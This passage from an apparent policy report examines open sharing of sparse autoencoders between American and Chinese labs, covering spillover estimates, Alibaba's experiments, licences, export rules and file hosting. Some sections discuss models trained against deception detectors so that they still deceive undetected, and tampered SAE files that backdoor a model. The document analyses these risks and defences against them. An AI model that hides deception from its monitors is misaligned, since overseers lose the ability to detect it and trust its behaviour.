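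Alibaba designed and ran both experiments on its own models, and doesn't show that it used either method in a released product. The clearest report of practical use concerns a Japanese company, Rakuten. According to Mallagundla and Patel, Rakuten used probes on SAE features to detect personal data in production, and these worked better on real traffic than other kinds of probe.

Alibaba could have run these experiments without publishing its sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but outsiders need them to check the results. Qwen3-8B, its layer-30 SAE and WildJailbreak are all public, so an American laboratory could repeat the training with its own synthetic examples and test whether the rise in successful attacks was due to chance or caused by the method.

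## The costs of sharing

A laboratory may publish a dictionary so that others can check its model for dangerous behaviour, but competitors can also download it to help build a better product. Such work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both safety research and the development of more capable models.

Capability spillover is a gain in the performance or usefulness of the recipient's models that comes from work shared for understanding or safety. In symbols,

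spillover = P₁ − P₀

where P₁ is the performance that the recipient reaches with the shared work, and P₀ is the performance that the same developer would have reached without it. P₀ is hard to estimate, because a developer who lacks one tool will usually try another. If P₀ is the performance of a model that nobody tried to improve, the spillover will look too large.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes the worry that shared safety work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere from the worry that it could help a rival catch up with the leader. If a tool improves American and Chinese models equally, only the first worry applies, because the gap between them stays the same.

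The argument against open release has four premises:

1. Understanding a model helps people improve it.
2. Developers in the rival country use the open tools.
3. Their gain is material compared with what they would have achieved anyway.
4. The harm from that gain outweighs the benefit to safety.

### New architectures inspired by interpretability

The best-known evidence that understanding models helps people improve them comes from American research. In 2022 Olsson and others at Anthropic argued that induction heads, which repeat earlier sequences such as "Harry Potter", account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

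Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this work to design a replacement for attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with n², where n is the number of tokens in the text. A state space model instead keeps a running summary, and its computation grows with about n log n. At 65,536 tokens, n² is roughly 4,000 times as large as n log₂ n. But state space models were worse at language, and the researchers, most of them at Stanford, wanted to know why.

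The researchers trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special symbol appears in the middle of a sequence, followed by a letter, and the model has to give that letter when the symbol returns at the end. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to answer "2" when "a" returns. Attention scored 100% on both tasks, while an older state space model, S4D, scored 35.6% on induction and 86.0% on associative recall. They concluded that state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what followed a particular event and comparing tokens in different places. They built a new layer, H3, with both abilities, and it scored 100% and 99.8%.

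They then trained larger models on ordinary web text. The table gives the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention in every layer) | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

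H3, the layer inspired by interpretability, came close to the Transformer on its own and beat it when combined with two attention layers. But Gated State Spaces, an older design that scored only 6.8% on the induction task, also beat the Transformer when combined with two attention layers. With those layers added to both designs, H3 led Gated State Spaces by only 0.2 points.

A few months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalized H3 into a design that needs no attention. They chose their test tasks from the same interpretability research, an approach that *Zoology* (2023) calls "mechanistic design". With 335 million parameters, their model matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation in training.

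Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, reported in 2023 that the work on induction heads was a core motivation for two capability papers, apparently these two, and that the researchers who wrote them had confirmed this. Their post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, started much of the debate on this subject. However, associative recall is much older than Anthropic's work. *Zoology* traces it to research on memory from 1969, and lists papers from 2014 onwards that tested neural networks on nearly the same task. The Stanford researchers might therefore have found the weakness of state space models without Anthropic, though perhaps later.

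In the online discussion *Interpretability externalities case study*, one participant replied that, as far as they knew, no advance of this kind had contributed to state-of-the-art models. That was fair when H3 and Hyena were new, but developers have since had years to build on both designs, so the reply doesn't establish how much either has contributed to current models.

The premise is easier to defend if "interpretability" includes any study of a model's internals. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, uses this broad definition and credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements, though it acknowledges that some of this study may have been informal. But developers can study their own models informally without any released dictionary. The argument against open release needs evidence that developers gained from other people's tools.

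### Alibaba's work on language switching

The clearest such evidence comes from Alibaba. Models that can write in many languages sometimes slip into the wrong one, for example by putting Chinese characters in a Thai answer. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to train this fault out of five models. The team took the SAEs for two Gemma 2 models from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and those for Llama-3.1-8B from the Fudan group's Llama Scope, and trained its own for two Qwen3 models.

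Deng and colleagues found that a Chinese-language feature's score, measured before ReLU sets negative scores to zero, rises over the last few tokens before a model switches to Chinese. When they subtracted the feature's direction from the activation just before the switch, the model switched less often. Subtracting an English feature's direction had little effect.

Steering of this kind requires extra software whenever the model runs, and strong steering can damage other abilities. Deng and colleagues therefore changed the model's training instead. To keep it from slipping into Chinese, they did the following:

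1. They ran text in many languages through the model and computed ν = μ − γ for every feature, where μ is the feature's average strength on Chinese text and γ is its average strength on text in other languages. They chose the two features with the highest ν in each of the last two layers.
2. For each chosen feature, they estimated its average score α on text in each other language.
3. While training on a text that wasn't Chinese, they computed ReLU(f − α) for each chosen feature at each token. This is zero if the score is at or below its average, and otherwise equals the excess.
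4. They added up these amounts over the features and averaged them over the tokens to get L_reduce. The total loss was L = L_text + λL_reduce, where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the example answer and λ sets the weight of the new term.

Suppose a Chinese feature has an average score of −2 on Thai text. A score of −3 adds nothing to the loss, and a score of 1 adds 3. A score of −1 adds 1 because it is above the average. The researchers also tried a threshold of zero, under which a score of −1 would add nothing, but this usually worked less well.

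The new term gives the model a signal that ordinary training lacks. L_text rewards the model for matching a good answer, but no training example switches language by mistake, so the model gets no direct correction for that mistake. After training, the model runs without the SAE.

### How much the SAEs contributed

Deng and colleagues compared SASFT with two methods that use no SAE. One was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek had used against the same fault in R1. It rewards an answer according to the share of its words that are in the right language. The other was a token penalty, which adds to the loss

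β × (average total probability of Chinese tokens)

where the average runs over all positions in the answer and β sets the weight. It needs only a list of the Chinese tokens in the model's vocabulary.

The test for switches into Chinese used 3,446 prompts in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, with eight answers to each. An answer counted as a failure if it contained even one Chinese character. The table shows the failure rates after training on the larger of two datasets.

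| Model | Ordinary training | With GRPO | With token penalty | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.67% | 0.42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.96% | 0.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16% | 0.52% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

These rates are more reliable than the percentage reductions that Deng and colleagues report with them. For Qwen3-8B, they report reductions of 14% for GRPO and 27% for the token penalty, although both methods ended at 0.70%.

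SASFT did best in every row, and in 28 of 30 comparisons once Russian, Korean and the smaller dataset are included, with GRPO doing better in the other two. The method clearly works, but the spillover is smaller than the headline reductions suggest, because a developer without SAEs could have used the token penalty instead. For Qwen3-1.7B, SASFT cut the rate by 0.59 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but by only 0.31 points compared with the penalty. For Qwen3-8B, the difference from the penalty was 0.04 points, or about 11 answers out of 27,568, which could easily be chance.

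The researchers also chose prompt languages in which switching was fairly common, so people who write in English or French would probably notice even less. The models did not improve on every test. After training on the smaller Chinese dataset, Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points on a broad knowledge test and gained about 2 on programming.

*SASFT* shows that Alibaba, a major Chinese developer, does use the open tools but depended little on SAEs trained by others. Deng and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to test the method on other companies' models. Those SAEs don't fit Alibaba's Qwen models, but the company could afford to train its own. All it needed from abroad was the knowledge of how to build an SAE, which American laboratories had published in papers.

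A small company that adapts Llama for customers in Vietnam would gain more directly from the shared files, since it could download Llama Scope and start using it immediately. The company could be based in the United States, China, or elsewhere.

### Training against endless repetition

*Qwen-Scope* describes how Alibaba's researchers later used SAEs in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each a reward, and the training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

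The Qwen Team first tried steering the model towards better answers that it could then learn from, but this didn't work. Steering was not enough to produce correct answers to problems that take several exact steps, and it could make the text less fluent. This suggests that a rival may find it hard to use a feature dictionary to improve a model's reasoning.

The team then did the reverse and used steering to produce bad answers. It wanted to remove endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck writing the same passage. This fault is so rare that it seldom appears in ordinary training. For example, a model might write eight answers, with each normal answer scoring 1 and each repetitive one scoring 0. If all eight are normal, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing about repetition. If one is repetitive, the average is 7/8, so that answer scores well below average and training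 makes it less likely.

To find the relevant features, the team collected repetitive answers and compared activations at each repeated token's first and last appearance. Some features had become much stronger by the last. Amplifying these features made a model repeat itself, and suppressing them reduced repetition. But they were also active when repetition was appropriate, such as when a user had asked the model to copy out a question. Penalising them, as in SASFT, might therefore have damaged a useful ability. Instead, the team amplified them in one answer per group, so that each group was likely to contain a repetitive answer.

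Repetition fell sharply in all three models tested, but only modestly with the same training without the steered answers. The effect on other abilities was mixed. The table compares scores after ordinary reinforcement learning and after the version that used SAEs.

| Model | School mathematics in several languages | Following instructions | Choosing a plausible continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.5 → 52.4 | 40.1 → 40.4 | 40.0 → 40.9 |
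| Qwen3-8B | 71.0 → 72.4 | 70.4 → 69.0 | 60.9 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.6 → 82.4 | 72.3 → 71.3 | 69.5 → 69.2 |

The Qwen Team concludes that the method "does not uniformly improve general-purpose capability". Still, mathematics scores rose in all three models, by almost 6 points in one, the largest gain in either of Alibaba's experiments. The scores may have risen because a model stuck in a loop never reaches its final answer, so removing the loops lets it finish problems it could already solve.

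Again, the spillover depends on what the Qwen Team could have done without SAEs. A developer could make a repetitive answer by pasting the same paragraph twenty times. The model might learn less from such text than from text it generated itself, but the team doesn't report trying this. Because the comparison included no simpler method, the experiment shows that repetitive examples help, but not that a developer needs SAEs to make them.

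The team published its method, so American developers can now copy the idea, and this spillover also goes from China to the United States. Neither paper reports that Alibaba used the techniques in a model it released to customers.

### When developers train against a safety tool

Hobbhahn and Chan raised another risk. If researchers publish tools for detecting deception, developers may train their models against those tools. The models could then pass the published tests and still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. This risk doesn't depend on any gain in capability.

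SASFT is a harmless example of training against an SAE feature. The training lowers the Chinese feature's score, and Deng and colleagues could check the result independently by looking for Chinese characters in the answers. Deception has no such obvious sign in the text. If a developer lowered the score of a deception feature in the same way, the model might deceive people less, or it might represent deception along a direction that the SAE doesn't pick up. The developer wouldn't know which had happened and could no longer rely on the feature as a warning sign.

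Hobbhahn and Chan suggested keeping some safety tests in reserve for this reason. That is harder with a public dictionary, because anyone with the file can train against any feature in it. Knowing the features can also help people weaken a model's safeguards, and the Qwen Team acknowledges that interpretability research doesn't yet provide enough protection against misuse.

### The debate over publishing

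Hobbhahn and Chan thought publication was good as long as it didn't advance capabilities more than safety, since outsiders could build on the work, criticise it and join the field. They recommended judging each project separately, sharing work with high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people first and making other work public. They considered basic insights into neural networks the riskiest, detection methods less risky, and another example of a known kind of circuit hardly risky at all.

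The people they consulted disagreed about how openly to share research. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wanted a large community whose members shared results freely with each other, kept them from everyone else and promised not to use them to advance AI capabilities. Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, strongly opposed secrecy. He wanted a large field that included academics with other interests, and accepted that "do no harm" was too high a standard for it. He thought most research that would cause harm if published was not worth doing.

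Both sides also cited the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. In a hypothetical example, a release makes 100 safety researchers 10% more productive and 10,000 developers 0.5% more productive. Safety research gains the equivalent of 10 people and development gains 50, so a critic can argue that most of the benefit goes to capabilities. A defender can reply that safety is catching up, because it grew by 10% and development by only 0.5%. A reader of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* made the defender's argument, and a participant in the *Interpretability externalities case study* discussion made one close to the critic's. Which argument is right depends on whether safety needs a fixed amount of work or has to keep pace with capabilities, which can't be determined by counting researchers.

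Another reader expected progress on safety and capabilities to be inseparable. This reader thought a tool good enough to explain exactly how a model works would be very useful for making it both safe and more powerful, while today's tools aren't much help with either. Nanda likewise thought interpretability had so far had little effect on safety or capabilities because researchers weren't very good at it yet.

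If that is right, the small gains in Alibaba's experiments are weak evidence about the gains from better tools. Hobbhahn and Chan made a similar point about publication in general. A few findings have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't assume that a major one will be harmless.

### Whether the gain outweighs the benefit

Whether a release helps a rival also depends on what the publisher already has. Bucknall and colleagues expect shared infrastructure for safety research to add little to capabilities, because so much AI research software already exists. They also think it is unlikely to give a rival a large relative advantage, since every party has access to it.

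This second point is less convincing for a one-sided release. A laboratory that publishes its own tool gains no new tool, while a rival may gain one. The laboratory gets something back only if outsiders find errors, improve the tool or discover something with it. Google DeepMind benefited in this way from releasing the first Gemma Scope, whose flaws it tried to correct in the second.

The argument against openness is weak for the SAE suites released so far. Each suite fits only one model or family. The best-documented use by a rival's developer reduced a fault that affected about one answer in a hundred, and simpler methods achieved part of that reduction. The safety benefits are also mostly unproven, but outsiders have used shared suites to test labels, compare features with simpler probes and repeat findings on other models. Those checks would be much harder if only a few trusted groups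 had access to the suites. Such a restriction would probably have excluded either the Fudan researchers or some of the people who later tested their work.

The argument is stronger for methods. A new training rule or an insight into attention can apply to any model, including a rival's best one. Alibaba could replace Gemma Scope with its own SAEs because it already knew how to make them. A government that restricted the sharing of trained SAEs but not papers would mostly inconvenience university groups, which can't afford to train their own.

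## Licences, laws, platforms and trust in shared files

Companies, as well as governments, can restrict shared work. Those that publish models and dictionaries set the terms for using them, and one American website hosts most of the files. Researchers may also stop downloading files if they can't tell whether somebody has tampered with them.

### What the licences allow

A licence gives people permission in advance to copy, change or redistribute someone else's work. A single experiment can require many licences. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with plain neurons using models from three companies and transcoders from several makers. Their paper lists the terms for each.

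| Item | Made by | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Meta | Llama Community Licences |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Llama Scope transcoders | Fudan | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3 transcoders | "mwhanna" | MIT |
| Cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 | "mntss" | Author's permission |

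The standard Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let anyone use, change and redistribute a file, even commercially, as long as they keep the licence notice. CC-BY-4.0 allows the same if users credit the maker. Stanford HAI points out that Apache 2.0 also protects users from being sued over the licensor's patents, while MIT doesn't.

Google and Meta wrote their own terms for their models. Both forbid certain uses, and Meta also requires companies to get a separate licence if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out.

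Each licence covers only its own file. The Fudan group's licence allows a company to build a product on Llama Scope, but the company also needs Llama, so it has to follow Meta's terms too. Someone who wants permissive terms throughout could combine a Qwen3 model with the "mwhanna" transcoders. Of the combinations Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, this one has the fewest conditions, and it is based on a Chinese model.

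They used the "mntss" transcoders with the author's permission, presumably because these had no public licence. None of the other files required contacting the author.

Chinese licences used to be stricter. According to Stanford HAI, Alibaba limited the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to research in 2024, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model that December. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Their success put pressure on competitors. The Chinese technology company Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. The one condition Moonshot AI kept for Kimi K2 is that companies must credit the model if their product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

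Any of these companies could choose stricter terms for its next model, but it would have much more trouble changing the terms for models it has already released, because Apache 2.0 and CC-BY-4.0 are irrevocable for people who follow their conditions. A laboratory that has Qwen3-8B can keep studying it whatever Alibaba decides about later models.

### Alibaba's conditions for Qwen-Scope

Alibaba attached more conditions to its SAEs than to the Qwen3 models they are used to interpret. At the end of *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also prohibits using them to produce and spread harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or incendiary content. Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses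 permission to use the SAEs, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean.

"Socialist core values" is an official phrase in China. The country's 2023 rules for generative AI require AI services offered to the public to uphold these values, so Alibaba may just have used standard wording.

The prohibition also appears under the heading "Caution" on a *Qwen-Scope* model card, where people get the files. The card lists the licence as "other", named "qwen", and links to a separate licence file. It is unclear from the card whether the caution is part of that licence, or which one applies if they conflict. Users therefore can't assume that the SAEs have the same Apache terms as the model.

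Most safety research is probably allowed, since the first prohibition concerns purposes other than scientific research. The Qwen Team suggests using the SAEs to look for signs of deception and hidden objectives, and to compare a model before and after further training.

But suppose an American researcher finds a feature that is active whenever Qwen avoids a political subject, suppresses it, and publishes the answers Qwen then gives. Her purpose is scientific, but Alibaba might consider the answers harmful information, and it isn't clear that the second prohibition makes an exception for science. Someone who amplifies a feature related to violence to test a safeguard, and publishes the results, has a similar problem.

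Commercial users have less protection. A company that uses Qwen-Scope to steer its customer-service chatbot isn't doing scientific research, and steering arguably interferes with the model's capabilities. Yet the subtitle of *Qwen-Scope* calls the SAEs "Development Tools", and many of the paper's experiments change how a model behaves. Alibaba presumably doesn't mean to forbid the uses it advertises, but a cautious company would want written confirmation.

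Alibaba might find these conditions hard to enforce abroad. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects trained weights, and Alibaba can't delete a file from someone else's computer. The conditions may still discourage people from using the SAEs. Violators "bear all legal liabilities", and Alibaba decides what counts as a violation, so a university's lawyers could advise against the risk. Jin and colleagues suspected that similar caution kept the names of Chinese models out of American patents.

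A researcher who can't accept the conditions can train a new SAE. Kroonen (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* and released the result under Apache 2.0. It covers the output of one MLP block, whereas Qwen-Scope covers the residual stream at all 32 layers of the same model.

### Export rules and government policy

American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, along with equipment for making advanced chips. Two long-standing exclusions in the Export Administration Regulations have kept papers and downloadable files largely outside such controls.

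The first exclusion covers published information. Software or technical knowledge counts as published once the public can get it and is free to share it, and posting it on an open website is enough. The second exclusion covers fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published. Researchers lose this exclusion if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

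Together, these exclusions make open release legally simpler than private cooperation. A company in San Francisco that posts an SAE for everyone doesn't need an export licence for the people in Shanghai who download it. But before it sends an unpublished SAE to one laboratory in Shanghai, its lawyers have to check whether the rules cover the file and whether the laboratory is on a restricted list. They may well conclude that no licence is needed, but the check takes time, and a volunteer who maintains a library has no lawyers to do it. The company and the laboratory could avoid the check by working in public, for example through GitHub.

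In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have directly controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Even without the exemption, that threshold would have been far above the computing power used for anything in interpretability. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. The first Gemma Scope took a little over 20% of that, or roughly 6 × 10²², which is less than a thousandth of the threshold. A future rule could define the controlled technology differently, for instance by what a tool does instead of how much computing it took. That would make interpretability tools easier to include, though regulators would have to decide what to do about files that are already public.

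The Chinese government has encouraged open release, mostly indirectly. Stanford HAI traces this support at least to a 2017 national AI plan. A more recent policy document encourages academic organisations to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess researchers. That gives a university group like Fudan's a career reason, beyond citations, to publish its dictionaries. China's foreign ministry also promotes open-source AI abroad, in implicit contrast to American export controls.

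The Chinese government's support for open models could end quickly. In December 2025, Stanford HAI found no sign of an imminent change, but thought that a serious AI accident or a threat to national security might lead the government to restrict them. Some DeepSeek executives already reportedly faced travel restrictions. The government had also reined in the country's large technology platforms from late 2020, after years of letting them grow.

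Companies may stop releasing open models for commercial reasons before any government intervenes. An open model earns nothing directly, so developers hope that its users will pay for something else. Alibaba can sell them cloud computing, but DeepSeek has no cloud business. Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether any of these strategies will pay off in the long run. If they don't, researchers could lose access to new models even if no one decides to restrict research.

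### Where the files are

Hugging Face, an American company, hosts most of the models and dictionaries discussed so far. In September 2026, the chip company Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face. Nvidia needs the American government's permission to sell its most advanced chips in China, so it may find it harder than an independent company would to refuse a request to limit Chinese access to files.

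Hugging Face became unavailable to ordinary users in mainland China in 2023, although Chinese groups still publish there for the rest of the world. The main alternative is ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. The title page of *Qwen-Scope* links to both sites, so Alibaba evidently expects users inside and outside China.

People also copy releases to other sites. The *Qwen-Scope* model card described above is also on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. That copy includes the caution, but its licence link still goes to Hugging Face, so a user in mainland China can read the prohibition but may not be able to open the licence.

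American software relies on Hugging Face in a similar way. Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* lists the Qwen-Scope SAEs that SAELens can load for one model and identifies them by their Hugging Face repository. Neuronpedia's page for *Qwen-Scope* also links there. If Hugging Face removed the repository, the SAELens command for loading these SAEs would stop working for anyone who hadn't already downloaded them, even if the same files were still on ModelScope.

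Losing Hugging Face would inconvenience Qwen-Scope users only briefly. Each Qwen-Scope file contains four arrays of numbers: the encoder and decoder matrices and their offsets. The model card shows how to extract features from them without SAELens, using a few lines of PyTorch, the most common software library for neural networks. SAELens's maintainers could also point it to another site. The loss would do more damage to less popular work, such as a student's single SAE that nobody has copied elsewhere.

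Companies can withdraw services more easily than files. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling access to its Claude models to companies more than half owned by companies from China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever the customer is based. A researcher at such a company can't use Claude to label features, but can still read everything Anthropic publishes about interpretability, so the ban has little effect on the exchange of methods. Such a ban would matter more if a widely used tool worked only through a company's paid service.

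### Checking a downloaded file

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a tampered SAE file can alter a model's behaviour. The researchers, at Humboldt University in Berlin, altered their own copies of public SAEs and don't report finding a tampered file in circulation. Such files endanger people who run a downloaded SAE as part of a model, but not those who only look up features on a website.

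Ahlers and colleagues recommend several safeguards but didn't test any of them. The cheapest is a checksum, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file:

c = H(f)

Here f is the file, H is a public function and c is the resulting code. With the common function SHA-256, c has 64 characters, and changing even one number in f gives a completely different c. If the publisher announces c and a user calculates the same code from the download, their files are the same. The check takes minutes, even for one of the larger Qwen-Scope sets, whose 48 files contain about 26 billion numbers.

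Users need to get the checksum from a place that an attacker can't change. If it is on the same page as the file, someone who takes over the publisher's account can replace both. To help users detect this, the publisher can digitally sign the checksum with a secret key, and users can verify the signature with a public key they obtained earlier. Signing takes almost no effort, but the publisher has to protect the secret key, and sites that copy the file have to copy the signature too. Users can also compare the copies on Hugging Face and ModelScope, which would reveal a change made to only one of them.

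The Qwen-Scope files are in PyTorch's own format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Older versions of PyTorch run any such instructions when someone opens a file, but newer versions block this by default. A publisher can remove the risk by converting the files to safetensors, another common format, which holds only numbers and basic descriptions of them.

Checksums and signatures don't help someone who distrusts the publisher. An American researcher who distrusts Alibaba, or a Chinese researcher who distrusts Google, learns from a valid signature only that the file came from that company. To check the contents, they could train their own SAE and compare it with the published one.

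### What independent retraining costs

Training one SAE is fairly cheap. Kroonen needed about four hours on one RTX 4090 gaming card to collect the activations and train on them. But he used only about 50 million tokens of text. His computer processed about 5,440 tokens a second when collecting activations, so reading 8 billion tokens, as some published SAEs have done, would take

8,000,000,000 / 5,440 ≈ 1.47 million seconds

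or about 17 days, before any training.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their transcoders on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors. A transcoder for one layer of a small model took about three hours and roughly 490 million tokens. They also trained five sets of transcoders, each covering every layer of Gemma 3 4B, in about 140 hours of processor time, or 28 hours per set. That is less than an hour per layer, perhaps because a single run of the model provides activations for all the layers.

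Qwen-Scope has 544 SAEs. At 50 minutes to three hours each, retraining them all would take one H200 about 19 to 68 days. The true figure would be higher because several of the Qwen models are much larger than Gemma 3 4B. A company could easily afford this, but for a university group it would defeat the purpose of downloading the suite. Checking only the layers used in an experiment would be much more practical.

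More seriously, an honest copy wouldn't match the original. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's pairs of transcoders, which differed only in their random starting values, most features appeared in only one transcoder of each pair. In the table, a feature counts as appearing in both if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other transcoder.

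| Features in the dictionary | Found in both | Share of dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Even in the smallest dictionary, about 70% of the features had no counterpart, although nobody had tampered with anything. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that SAEs trained from different starting values also differ in most of their features. A mismatch between a downloaded dictionary and a retrained one is therefore not evidence of tampering.

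This is partly because many features hardly move during training. In two Top-K transcoders with 262,000 features, those that didn't match a neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while those that did match one ended up almost perpendicular to theirs.

A publisher could make checking easier by releasing the SAE's starting values along with the code, the training text and the order in which the text was used. Someone else could then repeat the run and should get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences between processors. The Fudan group has already published the code and text for Llama Scope, so it would have little to add. Alibaba would have to either train another version on public text or release part of its private pretraining text, which it is unlikely to do.

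### Testing behaviour instead

Users can also test how the model behaves with the SAE running inside it. Ahlers and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with and without the SAE on a wide range of prompts, including versions of the same prompt that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as formatting. They advise against relying only on the usual measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

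But untampered SAEs also change a model's behaviour. Ahlers and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 139 programming tasks, inserting an original Llama Scope SAE at one layer at a time. The model solved 67.6% of the tasks without an SAE. With one, the median across layers was 20.1%, and the results ranged from zero to 68.3%.

The Fudan group had found that its SAEs carried over from the base version of Llama to this one, but reasonably good reconstructions of the activations are evidently not enough for the model to write working code. A user who saw such a drop might suspect tampering when the cause was ordinary reconstruction error.

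A second SAE from a trusted source would give a fairer comparison, because it would show how much change to expect from an honestly made file. It wouldn't need to have the same features, so differences between training runs would matter less. Many models have no such SAE, and Ahlers and colleagues note that good ones are scarce. One group could train a comparison SAE for a popular model and publish it with the test results, so others wouldn't have to repeat the work. They would still have to trust that group, and nobody has yet established how large a difference in behaviour should count as a warning.

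## Whether open exchange shows that rival states could share more

The American and Chinese governments could pay for a trusted comparison SAE together. It would describe a model that anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal a secret. The exchange that already exists between researchers in the two countries suggests a broader argument for this kind of support:

1. Researchers in both countries already exchange interpretability tools freely.
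2. The exchange saves work and lets people test each other's findings.
3. Nobody has traced serious harm to it.
4. Governments could therefore support such sharing at low risk.

This "argument from practice" is a reconstruction, not a particular advocate's wording. Bucknall and colleagues come close to the first premise when they point out that American and Chinese researchers continue to cooperate on AI although their governments cooperate much less. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. But Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation one research area at a time, and they don't conclude that further cooperation would be safe.

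The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that government-supported sharing would resemble the sharing that already happens. "Support" could mean leaving published files alone, paying for more of them, or setting up joint work on models whose weights are secret. Past exchange is good evidence about the first, fairly good evidence about the second, and hardly any evidence about the third, because it has never included joint work on secret models.

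### Four risks of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues consider several risks of cooperation. As described earlier, safety research could make AI more powerful everywhere or help a rival catch up. Cooperation could also expose sensitive information about other technology. For example, two countries that jointly studied how AI might attack digital infrastructure would need to discuss how their own infrastructure works. Finally, a partner could use its access to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

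Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. Protocols are written rules and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software. Evaluations test a model's abilities and safety.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
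|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, but add that rivals needn't avoid the other two.

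Interpretability is not one of the four areas and appears only indirectly, under infrastructure, where Bucknall and colleagues cite the nnsight library as an example of research software. Infrastructure has the worst ratings in the table, mostly for reasons that concern shared computers and national systems. Someone could use a computing cluster meant for safety research to train a dangerous model, and connecting the cluster to existing systems could reveal how those systems work. A published dictionary for an open model has neither problem, so the ratings alone are not enough reason for governments to stay away from interpretability tools.

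Tampering is a risk for dictionaries too, as the Berlin experiments with altered SAEs showed. For jointly built verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest working in the open and paying people who find flaws. The same approach would suit SAEs. The two countries could also agree on a protocol for how publishers should sign their files, and protocols are the area with the lowest ratings.

Interpretability doesn't fit well under verification, at least for now. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between finding out what data a model was trained on, which is assessment, and confirming that it was trained on a particular dataset, which is verification. Verification is safer between rivals because they can agree in advance what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A researcher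 with a feature dictionary often wants to find something nobody knew about, and a government might not want a rival to do that with its best model.

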